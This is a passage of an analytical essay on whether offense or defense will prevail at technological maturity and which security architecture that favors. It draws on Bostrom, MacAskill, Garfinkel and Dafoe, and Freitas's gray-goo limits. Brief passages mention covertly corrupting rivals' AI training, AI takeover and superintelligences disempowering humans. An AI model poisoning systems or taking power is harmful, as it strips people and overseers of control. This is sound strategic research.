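# Can We Learn Whether Attack or Defense Will Win at Technological Maturity Before Choosing How to Secure Civilization?

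## The choice, and the unknown fact it depends on

A civilization reaches technological maturity when it has invented nearly every technology that can be built. Nobody knows when humanity will get there, or whether it will. Some people who study the long-term future think it is especially important whether destroying will then take more resources than protecting, or fewer. They argue that if destroying takes far fewer, civilization can be safe only under an authority strong enough to stop every attempt, but if protecting takes few, many independent powers can live side by side indefinitely. Humanity may commit itself to one of these arrangements long before it can observe the fact that ought to decide the choice.

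That fact is usually called the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, defender and goal. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a blog essay from 2026, illustrates it with an invasion. If the invader must spend three times as much as the defender to succeed, the ratio is 3:1 and the situation is defense-dominant. If the invader can succeed by spending half as much as the defender, it is offense-dominant. The balance between the same two countries can differ by goal, since a small population might easily hold half its territory but be spread too thinly to hold all of it. The mature balance is the balance that would hold at technological maturity.

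A security architecture is the lasting arrangement of power by which civilization protects itself from catastrophic attack. Under centralized security, one authority or coalition can monitor and stop dangerous activity everywhere. Under pluralistic security, many independent powers each protect themselves and none controls the rest. In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) named the most extreme form of centralization a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Centralized security can be much less extreme. Two superpowers acting together might be enough, or a treaty body with intrusive inspectors and the force to back them, as long as nobody can build dangerous technology undetected.

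### From the balance to an architecture

For the offense-dominant case, the argument runs like this:

1. At maturity there is some attack that a small group could carry out cheaply and that would destroy civilization.
2. No affordable defense would stop the attack after launch or contain the damage.
3. Somebody, somewhere, would attempt it whatever the penalty.
4. So civilization survives only if someone prevents every attempt beforehand.
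5. Only an authority that can see and act everywhere can do that.

Step 3 is a claim about large numbers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If, for illustration, each of those 8,000 makes one attempt and a single success destroys civilization, then a 99% chance of survival requires the police to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Bostrom notes that even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Harsher punishment would not help much, because it does not deter these people.

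Step 5 is more open to challenge, because states might each police their own territory with no authority above them. But if one state fails at this, or declines on grounds of privacy, it exposes all the others, and they would have to compel it. A coalition able to compel every state is already a central authority for this purpose. So the step holds if the attack needs only one safe haven, but it weakens if the attack takes a large industrial effort that neighbors could notice and stop by ordinary means.

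If defense is dominant, a power can protect itself for less than others must spend to break its defenses. Conquest is then unprofitable, a lone fanatic can do only limited damage, and nobody needs to control anybody else, so pluralism is safe, though not obligatory. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it has to hold for every attack that could end civilization. Cheap protection against missiles is little help if a pathogen gets through. A single attack that can't be defended against is enough to raise the argument for central authority.

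Showing that attacking is cheaper than defending is also not enough to show that civilization needs a central authority. Step 2 holds only if defense is impossible or ruinously expensive. An attack that costs a million dollars and takes a hundred million to prevent is offense-dominant by definition, but a rich society would pay to prevent it.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper is the best-known statement of the worry. He compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Humanity has pulled out mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some in shades of gray. It has never pulled out a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and it cannot put a ball back. To illustrate a black ball, he retells the story of Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but supposes that a battery, a piece of metal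 and two sheets of glass are enough to cause a nuclear explosion. In this version, secrecy fails because other physicists rediscover the method, and confiscation fails because old glass is everywhere and people hide batteries. In reality, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce for reasons that have nothing to do with careful policy.

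Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless it leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept every individual or small group preparing something that nearly everyone abhors, and they have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Self-interest is common, and some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so an event can qualify well short of extinction.

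Only some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes concern the offense-defense balance. Nuclear weapons that are easy to make are one example. Another is what he calls "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first escapes serious retaliation, so mutual fear can push two states into a war neither wanted. But he also counts technologies that tempt large numbers of people into small harms that add up, like a much worse version of global warming, and technologies with a hidden risk of accident. A world with cheap defenses against every deliberate attack could still be vulnerable in those ways. Some of the case for strong global governance would therefore remain even if it were firmly established that defense wins at technological maturity.

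"At some point" is also less specific than "at technological maturity". In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when the destructive technique arrives and closes if affordable protection arrives later. Civilization might go through a dangerous period before reaching a maturity in which defense dominates. In that case a temporary authority would be enough, provided such an authority can be temporary.

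Bostrom considers four remedies:

- **Restricting technology.** He dismisses a general halt as unrealistic and, if anyone achieved it, a catastrophe in itself. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones can buy time, but it offers no lasting solution where destruction keeps the advantage at maturity.
- **Changing people's motives.** This does little against an attack that needs one willing person. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from such attacks by only 5% or 10%, because the number of willing people that a future technology would require is uncertain across several orders of magnitude.
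- **Preventive policing** reliable enough to stop any individual or small group. His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon": everyone wears a device around the neck that streams video and sound to software, which passes suspicious scenes to human officers. At about $140 per person a year, he calculates, it would cost less than 1% of world output.
- **Global governance** strong enough to bind states even when they have powerful reasons to defect.

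He thinks the last two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities, but he does not conclude that humanity should build them. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he finds it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he largely sets aside the case against surveillance and world government as already familiar. He does claim that the hypothesis gives a reason for both measures, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Research on the balance between attack and defense could therefore matter to policy even if it never produced certainty, since lowering the probability from 50% to 10% would remove most of the reason for these measures.

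### What a wrong choice costs

If civilization settles on pluralism and the mature balance turns out to be badly offense-dominant, someone will eventually use the attack. The natural reason to prefer pluralism is that it keeps open the option to centralize if the danger becomes visible, but Bostrom doubts that a pluralistic world would do so in time. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Treaties can take decades to negotiate and surveillance systems years to build, while a published recipe for mass destruction might spread within hours or days. The option to centralize later is therefore useful only if the warning comes early enough to put these protections in place before such a recipe spreads.

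Now suppose that civilization centralizes and defense would have been easy all along. The loss is harder to see, because the catastrophe that the central authority exists to prevent would not have happened anyway. Bostrom lists some of the dangers: despots whom no rebellion can overthrow, stifling conformity among people who know that everything they do is recorded, and a world government that falls under a pernicious ideology and then permits no experiment that could reveal a better way. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that a global government would probably raise the risk of existential catastrophe. If so, centralizing could fail even at its own purpose.

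People disagree about how bad life under a monopoly of force would be. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a 2025 forum essay, makes the hopeful case. If advanced AI brings great abundance, keeping everyone in comfort would take a tiny share of the rulers' resources, so it would be enough for a few rulers to care slightly about other people. Those few could also protect their dependents by threatening to retaliate against any fellow ruler who tried to abandon them. A reader replied beneath the essay that people have an urge to dominate as well as an urge to help, and that in many of them the urge to dominate is stronger. The reader also argued that ordinary people gained political standing when firearms made them dangerous to their masters, and would lose it if they stopped being dangerous. This history is oversimplified, but the reader is right that the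 hopeful case is weak where it depends on the goodwill of a handful of people whom nobody else could remove.

### Why the choice may come first, and last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that an arrangement made this century could still bind people in a thousand years, even though empires have always fallen. Past rulers died, and they could not fix the values of their successors or leave behind institutions that reliably pursued their aims. Inventions, disasters and foreign rivals also kept upsetting their plans. MacAskill argues that technology could remove each of these sources of change, including new inventions, which end at technological maturity.

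His central mechanism is an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent would train an AGI to understand the text and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then give that AGI control of the police and the army, or build military and police machines that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from making disloyal ones. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. This would require AI systems that keep the goals their makers meant to give them, which no developer can yet guarantee. If developers could guarantee this, two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.

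MacAskill thinks the term "lock-in" is misleading because it suggests that changing course is impossible, when the people in power might be able to change course but never do so. He prefers a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and the set of likely outcomes is much smaller afterwards. Under this definition, a civilization could be locked in and still change a good deal from one century to the next.

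Both architectures can lock in. A global hegemon has no outside competitors, so it loses a long-standing source of pressure to reform. A pluralistic order can be just as durable if defense is strong enough that nobody can take resources from anyone else, and the initial distribution of resources may then last forever. In MacAskill's example of space settlement, if a star system is easy to hold and the first to arrive is allowed to keep it, whoever is most powerful when settlement begins stays powerful. A defense-dominant future is therefore not guaranteed to be fair, and the terms on which independent powers start out would matter a great deal.

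The commitment could also come well before anyone has the tools to make it permanent. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure forty more. A temporary authority meant to carry civilization through a dangerous period could become permanent this way, because the powers that would make it effective are much the same as the powers that would let it stay. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that an early settlement is likely for another reason. If one nation's technology lets it disable other militaries with little retaliation, that nation is unlikely to let the advantage lapse unused, so the unstable period ends fairly soon in a unipolar order, a multipolar one or a catastrophe. On that account, an architecture could emerge from a race without anyone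 choosing it.

MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen. He expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a judgment, and nobody has a way to measure it. But the case for studying the balance in advance requires only a fair chance that the decision will come early and be hard to reverse.

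Engineers usually learn how a technology fails by releasing an early version, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. *The Course Correct* points out that this method is of little use for potentially catastrophic biotechnologies or AI systems, because the failure people would need to learn from could itself be the catastrophe. The historical record can't provide the answer either. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that no statistics could settle Bostrom's hypothesis before someone draws a black ball. A long run of harmless inventions would look the same in a safe world as in a vulnerable one where nobody had yet drawn the black ball. Small accidents and foiled plots teach us mainly about weapons that already exist.

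### Who expects what

People who expect offense to win usually point to the cost of covering every gap. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that a defender must prepare for all threats at once, while an attacker can choose the one with the weakest protection. Releasing two pandemics together costs far less than preparing for two. An attacker can beat missile interceptors with faster missiles or more of them, or avoid them by leaving the bomb in a shipping container near Washington. Even a society that had mastered ordinary pandemics might have no answer to mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The essay concludes that the United States and China should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities and deny them to everyone else, and it accepts the resulting concentration of power. These examples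 show that some defenses are not worth their cost today, but they are much weaker evidence about technological maturity, when defenders would also have every tool that can exist.

Deterrence offers a middle course, at least while few powers hold the relevant technology. A state that feared a rival's monopoly on advanced AI could threaten to sabotage the rival's projects, by covertly corrupting the training of its models or by striking its data centers, and the rival could threaten the same in return. Neither would then dare to seek dominance. Like nuclear deterrence, this arrangement gets harder to sustain as the number of players grows. If the cost of building dangerous AI keeps falling, mutual threats may work only for a time.

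Some supporters of a multipolar order claim only that attack can be made unprofitable, not that defense will take few resources. Suppose an attacker gains G from success and loses L if caught and punished. If the chance of success is s and the chance of punishment is q, the attack is worthwhile only when s × G is greater than q × L. Defenders can lower s with better protection and raise q, which also tends to rise with the size of the plot. If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of giving it away, the chance of exposure is 1% for a plot of one and about 63% for a plot of a hundred. Deterrence therefore looks promising against wars between states but not against the lone destroyer in Bostrom's argument, who may not care about L in any case. It also requires that somebody survives to punish the attacker, and that the attacker cannot hide forces where rivals are unable to look,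 underground or in space.

*The Polarity Problem* argues that several superintelligent AI systems would probably be safer for humanity than a single one, since humans would be less likely to lose all their power, and then asks which outcome is more likely. Its models depend on how long an AI attacker needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop the defense, and how far the defender lags behind. On the simplest reading, the defender holds out if its lag plus its development time is less than the attacker's development time. Such leads matter a great deal during a race, but at maturity there is nothing left to develop. An order could therefore survive the race and then face a balance that favors attack, or fail before reaching a maturity that would have been safe.

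The Course Correct questions whether technology settles the matter. On its reading of almost fifty years of scholarship on war, weapons do not inherently favor attack or defense, and whether states fight depends more on strategy and diplomacy than on technology. This argument is useful when the attackers are governments, which can bargain and form alliances. It is less useful in the case that motivates the argument for central authority, where the attackers are a handful of people with nothing to bargain for.

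These writers disagree about politics, but much of their disagreement depends on whether attack or defense will win at technological maturity, which none of them can observe. Can anyone find out in time, without building the weapons that would reveal the answer? And how much is the answer worth, when the same money and talent could go into preparing for both possibilities?

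## Stating the question so that research could answer it

Before research could answer "Will attack or defense win?", the question would have to specify who attacks, with what resources and goal, against which defender, and which costs count. The answer can change with any one of these. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. A defender could win such a contest by switching the machine off if a successful defense didn't require keeping the system available to its users. With that requirement, the paper found no statistically significant difference between the two sides.

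### What the cost ratio measures

The cost ratio comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined the ratio for the seizure of territory. They were answering complaints that earlier work had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it.

The complaint about definitions was fair. In an article published the same year, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a situation offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual, because he thought conquering is almost never easier than defending. If most borders have a ratio of 3:1, a border with a ratio of 2:1 could be offense-dominant by Van Evera's definition and defense-dominant by Glaser and Kaufmann's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, which fits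 both definitions.

Measurement is the harder problem. The ratio includes the cost of an attack that would succeed, which researchers have to estimate because most such attacks never take place. The choice of unit also matters. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish resources such as dollars, capabilities such as the number and quality of armored divisions, and utility, meaning how much worse off the effort leaves each side. Dollars are easier to count, but strategy often depends on utility. A terrorist who wants to die loses nothing by dying, and putting a camera in every home might cost little money but greatly reduce liberty.

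Garfinkel and Dafoe also found hidden assumptions in the older definitions. If victory always takes three times the defender's spending, then $3 million beats $1 million and $6 million beats $2 million, so the balance cannot depend on how much the two sides spend. The older definitions also treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. To avoid these assumptions, Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

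E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success suited to the case, such as the area of land captured. One way to describe the balance is to fix the ratio of investments, for example by supposing that both sides spend the same, and ask how well the attacker would do. The other is to fix a level of success and ask for the smallest A that would achieve it against a given D, which generalizes the old cost ratio. Either result can change as D grows, so the balance is a curve, and a single ratio gives only one point on it.

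Suppose a country walls off half its border. Invaders can walk around the wall, so it adds almost no protection. If the country doubles its spending and walls off the whole border, the second half of the wall adds far more protection than the first.

### Why offense gains first and defense later

Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out for software. A program contains N flaws, and attackers and defenders both search for them. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a "zero-day", which the attacker can use. Assume that the two sides search independently, that no new flaws appear, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw until none remain. Then the expected number of zero-days is:

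E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 |
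| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Later the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

The cost ratio changes just as much. If the defender spends 50 units, an attacker needs to spend only 2 to expect one zero-day, a ratio of 1:25 in favor of offense. If the defender spends 99, the attacker must find all 100 flaws to expect one zero-day, so the ratio is about 1:1. If the defender spends 100, the attacker can't find a zero-day at any level of effort. The balance shifts from offense to defense even though the software and the people stay the same.

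Their model of a ground invasion behaves the same way. The front has ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through at a point. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as possible. If each army has 1 unit, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. The amount rises to 1.2 with 2 units each, falls back to 0.8 with 4, and reaches zero with 5.

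Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a point that the defender has covered poorly.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it gets through anywhere, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

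The number of zero-days may be the wrong measure of success for research on catastrophe, because one could be enough to cause it. Steadily reducing their number may therefore make the defender no safer. In the table's example, when both sides spend 90 units, the defender has missed ten flaws and the attacker has almost certainly found at least one of them. When both spend 99, the defender has missed only one, but the attacker has a 99% chance of having found it. That chance falls to zero only when the defender finds the last flaw.

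### Where defenders may never catch up

The most important condition at technological maturity is that defenders can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this holds for missile defense. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at each incoming missile. Then 4% of missiles get through, or 4 out of 100 and 400 out of 10,000. If both sides double their arsenals, the number of hits doubles, and this pattern continues until the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way at that density. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

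Software may not meet the condition either. Programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear, and then repair them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and repair as separate bottlenecks. In one of its scenarios, defenders get much better at repair but still fall behind because their ability to discover flaws doesn't keep up with attackers. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that adds AI systems to its business, and finds that even the company's best defense cannot fully compensate if the openings for attack grow faster than the number of systems. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that attackers study whatever defenders deploy and adapt to it, so each unit of defensive AI achieves less.

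It also matters how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that they tend to find different ones, which helps attackers even when defenders invest more, though it expects that the long-term trend may favor defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized search tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do, which would help defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many organizations may not make the heavy investments that would help them defend themselves.

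A balance that favors attackers today could therefore favor defenders at maturity, or the reverse. Garfinkel and Dafoe list three ways in which technology shifts the balance: it creates new forms of conflict, it changes how effective a given investment is within an existing form, and it increases the amount that each side can invest. At maturity the first two have stopped, but the third may not have, since a civilization can keep growing after it runs out of things to invent. Someone who saw only the first three rows of the table would wrongly conclude that more effort always helps attackers. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if attacks scale as they do in the missile example, a defense that copes with today's small numbers could fail against much larger ones.

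### What happens when nobody can stay ahead

The biggest spenders on AI usually get new capabilities first, which gives them time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper AI training: more people can afford any given level of performance, and the biggest spenders can reach a higher level than before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As long as performance can still improve, the biggest spenders stay ahead even as everyone else advances. They tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and they can use their better models to build defenses before others catch up.

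This advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, because followers catch up with leaders. Programs that recognize handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. At the ceiling, Pilz and colleagues argue, protection against misuse depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. They suggest that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

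Technological maturity would be a ceiling of this kind for nearly every technology at once. So even if leading AI companies can protect everyone today by staying a year ahead of criminals, we can infer little from that about a world in which no one can be a year ahead. But the ceiling would not limit quantity. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors could still run more copies of a model, or faster ones. A government with a million times the computing power of a terrorist cell would keep that advantage at maturity, and it could be decisive where defense means searching or watching. It might help much less against an attack that needs only one good design.

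### Is there one balance to find?

The Course Correct objects that "the" offense-defense balance does not exist. In its example, when Countryland attacks its rival Nationplace, the ratio is 3:1, which favors defense. When Nationplace attacks, it is 1:6, which favors offense. Multiplying the two gives 3:6, or 1:2, so the relationship as a whole favors offense. Countryland is bad at attacking Nationplace but even worse at defending against it, so it may prefer to strike first. A study of Countryland's attack alone would miss this.

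When a third country is included, a purely defensive measure can make the whole system more offense-dominant. Countryland builds walls, which improve its ratio as a defender against Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1 and the combined figure from 1:2 to 3:1. Its other neighbor, Stateground, has contagious biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls make such an attack much safer. If the combined balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes 1:50, the geometric mean of the two relationships is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4. The essay leaves open whether averaging is the right way to combine such figures.

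This objection is right about wars between states, and a study of them would have to model each rival as both attacker and defender. But the case for central authority rests mainly on the threat from small groups, and The Course Correct itself accepts that it makes sense to treat one side as always the defender in cases like bioterrorism by a lone individual. Averaging across kinds of attack is also the wrong method, because a civilization could survive nine kinds and be destroyed by a tenth.

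It may be enough to ask the narrower question of whether a small group can afford to cause irrecoverable harm. This replaces the ratio of attack costs to defense costs with the attacker's and defender's budgets, since a rich society can afford some defenses that cost more than the attack. A negative answer would remove the main argument for an authority that watches everybody, but it would not prove that pluralism is safe, since independent states could still destroy each other.

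The question also has to specify the number of attacks. Suppose each layer of a defense independently stops nine attacks in ten. Six layers let through one attack in a million, so the chance that at least one of 8,000 attacks succeeds is about 0.8%. With five layers, it is almost 8%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that more attacks also give defenders more chances to discover attackers and disrupt their operations. Speed also matters. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in how quickly defenders detect attacks, relative to how quickly attackers get past each layer, is equivalent to an exponential change in the number of attacks.

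### What each answer would have to prove

Here, defense-dominance means that every feasible attack has an affordable defense, and offense-dominance means that at least one does not. "Feasible" and "affordable" both refer to technology at maturity, so both claims are partly about things that nobody has invented yet.

Defense-dominance requires an answer to every attack, including those nobody has imagined. Offense-dominance requires only one attack, but there must be no affordable defense against it, including defenses nobody has imagined. A researcher who designed a terrible pathogen would still have to show that no such defense is possible, and a vaccine would deal with only that pathogen. To prove either claim, researchers would need an argument that covers whole classes of devices without listing each device. Other evidence can only make one answer more or less likely.

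The defenses must also be affordable together. Suppose there are fifty possible attacks and each would take 1% of world output to counter. Any one of these defenses is affordable, but all fifty would take half of everything the world produces. If civilization pays for only some of them, attackers can use the attacks it left undefended. Defenses can also interfere with each other, as Countryland's walls did. Pluralism therefore needs a compatible set of defenses that stops every attack and is affordable as a whole. But some defenses work against many attacks at once. Clean indoor air, for example, would slow most airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has designed yet.

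### Ten domains

A study would probably divide the problem into domains, such as biology, computer security and nuclear weapons, and estimate the chance that each is defensible. These estimates can look more reassuring than they are. If ten domains each have a 90% chance of being defensible, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are defensible is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). For a 90% chance overall, each domain would need a chance of about 99%.

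Independence here means that learning whether one domain is defensible would not change the estimate for any other. This probably doesn't hold, because if AI turns out to be very good at finding weaknesses before attackers do, several domains would become safer together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is this good, in which case each domain is 99% likely to be defensible, and a 20% chance that it is not, in which case each is only 54% likely to be. Each domain still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are defensible is now about 72%. In general, ten estimates of 90% are consistent with any joint probability from 0% to 90%, so researchers also need to examine what the domains have in common.

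Links between domains can also weaken defense. An attacker might hack into and disable the factories that make vaccines, so two domains that are defensible separately may not be defensible together. Researchers would have to assess such combined attacks as well as attacks within each domain.

The choice of domains also affects the result. An article from NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, considers six: land, sea, air, space, cyber and electromagnetic. At 90% each, these would give a joint probability of 53%, but they leave out biology. Splitting biology into viruses, bacteria and mirror life would lengthen the list without making the world more dangerous, so the estimate for each part would have to be higher than the estimate for the whole. Any list also needs an entry for domains nobody has thought of, which is the hardest to estimate.

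### The architecture changes the answer

The balance also depends on the security architecture, which knowing the balance is supposed to help us choose. Bono gives an example in which the attacker's technology stays the same but the organization of the defense changes the outcome. Suppose an attack on an undefended computer system has a 10% chance of success, and a defender can spend enough to make the odds ten times worse for the attacker. The chance falls to 1.1%. If the defender must spread the same effort over 100 systems that share no information, the chance at each is 9.3%, close to the 10% for an undefended system. But if every warning sign at one system fully improves detection at all the others, the number of systems no longer affects the chance of success.

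Bono also argues, without a formal proof, that separate organizations will spend too much on private protection, which partly just sends attackers to their neighbors, and too little on sharing information. The benefit in the model comes from pooling information, and independent powers could share warnings without a central authority, though rivals might not share enough.

Centralization would also make an attack harder to prepare if the central authority controlled dangerous materials and inspected every laboratory. But it would create a new target, because whoever captured the authority would gain control of everything it controls. So we need to ask both whether civilization would be safe under pluralism and whether it would be safe under centralization. The argument for central authority requires the first answer to be no and the second to be yes. If civilization would be safe under both,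 people can choose between them on other grounds, and if it would be safe under neither, central authority would not save it.

### A specification to start from

A study could begin with the following page. Its numbers are only starting values, and researchers should repeat the analysis with different values to see which numbers affect the answer.

- **Question:** At technological maturity, could a small group cause irrecoverable harm at a cost it can afford, despite the best defenses that civilization would be willing to maintain?
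- **Attacker:** Twenty people with two years to prepare and one ten-millionth of annual world output, which is roughly $10 million today. They have no help from a state, and they do not care whether they survive. Repeat for one person with a hundredth of that budget, and for a state with 1% of world output.
- **Knowledge:** The attackers can use any design that is physically possible, unless the architecture could realistically keep it secret. Repeat on the assumption that nothing stays secret.
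- **Goal:** Human extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Report smaller catastrophes separately.
- **Defender:** Civilization as a whole, which has had time to build its defenses but does not know which attack will come.
- **Defender's budget:** 5% of world output for all defenses together, including policing. Record losses of privacy and freedom, and the benefits lost by banning useful technology, separately from the money.
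- **Attempts and acceptable risk:** 8,000 attempts in a century, with at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds.
- **Architecture:** Answer once for pluralistic security and once for centralized security. Under centralized security, include attempts to capture or corrupt the central authority.
- **Domains:** List the kinds of attack to consider, the main combinations of them, and an allowance for kinds that nobody has thought of. State which estimates would rise or fall together.
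- **Scale:** Estimate the attacker's chance of success at several levels of spending on each side, since the balance may change sign between them.
- **Result:** For each architecture, give a probability that civilization would be safe, the domain that contributes most to the risk, and the finding that would do most to change the estimate. "We cannot tell" is an acceptable result if the study explains what is missing.

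## Reasoning from physical and mathematical limits

That specification concerns devices that nobody has built. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology, uses the term exploratory engineering for working out from known physical law what future devices could do, without being able to build them. According to the lecture summary in Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), such a method can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". Is the balance between attack and defense at technological maturity one of those questions?

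### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler's model case is the space rocket. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he points out that engineers in the early twentieth century could not build large aerospace vehicles. But they understood rocket physics and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminum structures, which was enough to make them confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that no physical law prevented this, though he had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems, according to the website Fourmilab's review of one of Drexler's books.

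The core of the argument is one equation:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, counting losses to gravity and air, and the exhaust from burning hydrogen with oxygen can reach about 4.4 kilometers per second. So m₀/m₁ must be about 8.5, and fuel must make up about 88% of the rocket's starting mass. That is hard for a single-stage rocket but much easier for one that drops its empty stages. An engineer who is unsure of the exhaust speed can assume a lower one and check that the design still works. Such results are lower bounds on what is achievable, since later builders should do at least as well.

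Physical law also sets upper limits. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13.4 megajoules per kilogram, so an engine powered only by this reaction cannot expel exhaust faster than about 5.2 kilometers per second.

But exploratory engineering cannot show that a list of devices is complete. In 1903 nobody knew about nuclear fission, so nobody could have listed the nuclear rocket, which heats its propellant with a reactor. Such a rocket can exceed that limit, which was correct but applied only to one kind of rocket. The balance between attack and defense at technological maturity depends on the whole list, so a design for even a powerful weapon or an effective shield tells us little about it. Limits are more useful, provided they apply to everything an attacker could use, as the speed of light does as far as anyone knows.

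The economist Robin Hanson points out in *My Critique Of Drexler* that the method is little help in predicting how soon anyone will acquire these capabilities. That matters less here than in most forecasting, because the question is about the end state. If Drexler is right in Edge's *Drexler's Law* that "physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law", maturity may even be easier to reason about than the next fifty years. Hanson also thinks Drexler is probably right that advanced manufacturing would usually cost little more than its energy, cooling and raw materials. If so, researchers could compare attack and defense in joules and kilograms, without guessing at prices.

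### How fast could replicators eat the biosphere?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tiny self-replicating machines might reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which became known as the "gray goo" problem. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) calculated how fast such machines could spread and whether anyone would notice in time.

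If a replicator and all its descendants each took 100 seconds to copy themselves, unchecked growth would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry the replicators around the world from a single site, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Shortages of chemical elements might slow them more. Sulfur is so scarce in living things that it could make copying up to 41 times slower, but only because the designs Freitas examined contain a lot of it, and a better design might not. Nobody knew how far designers could reduce the need for scarce elements. In a mailing-list reply, Finney (2000) called it "pretty questionable" whether anyone could make a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, as one of Freitas's airborne scenarios requires.

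Waste heat sets a firmer limit. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets hotter. The final doubling of the replicators releases the most heat, so the shortest time it can take without pushing the surface above temperature T is:

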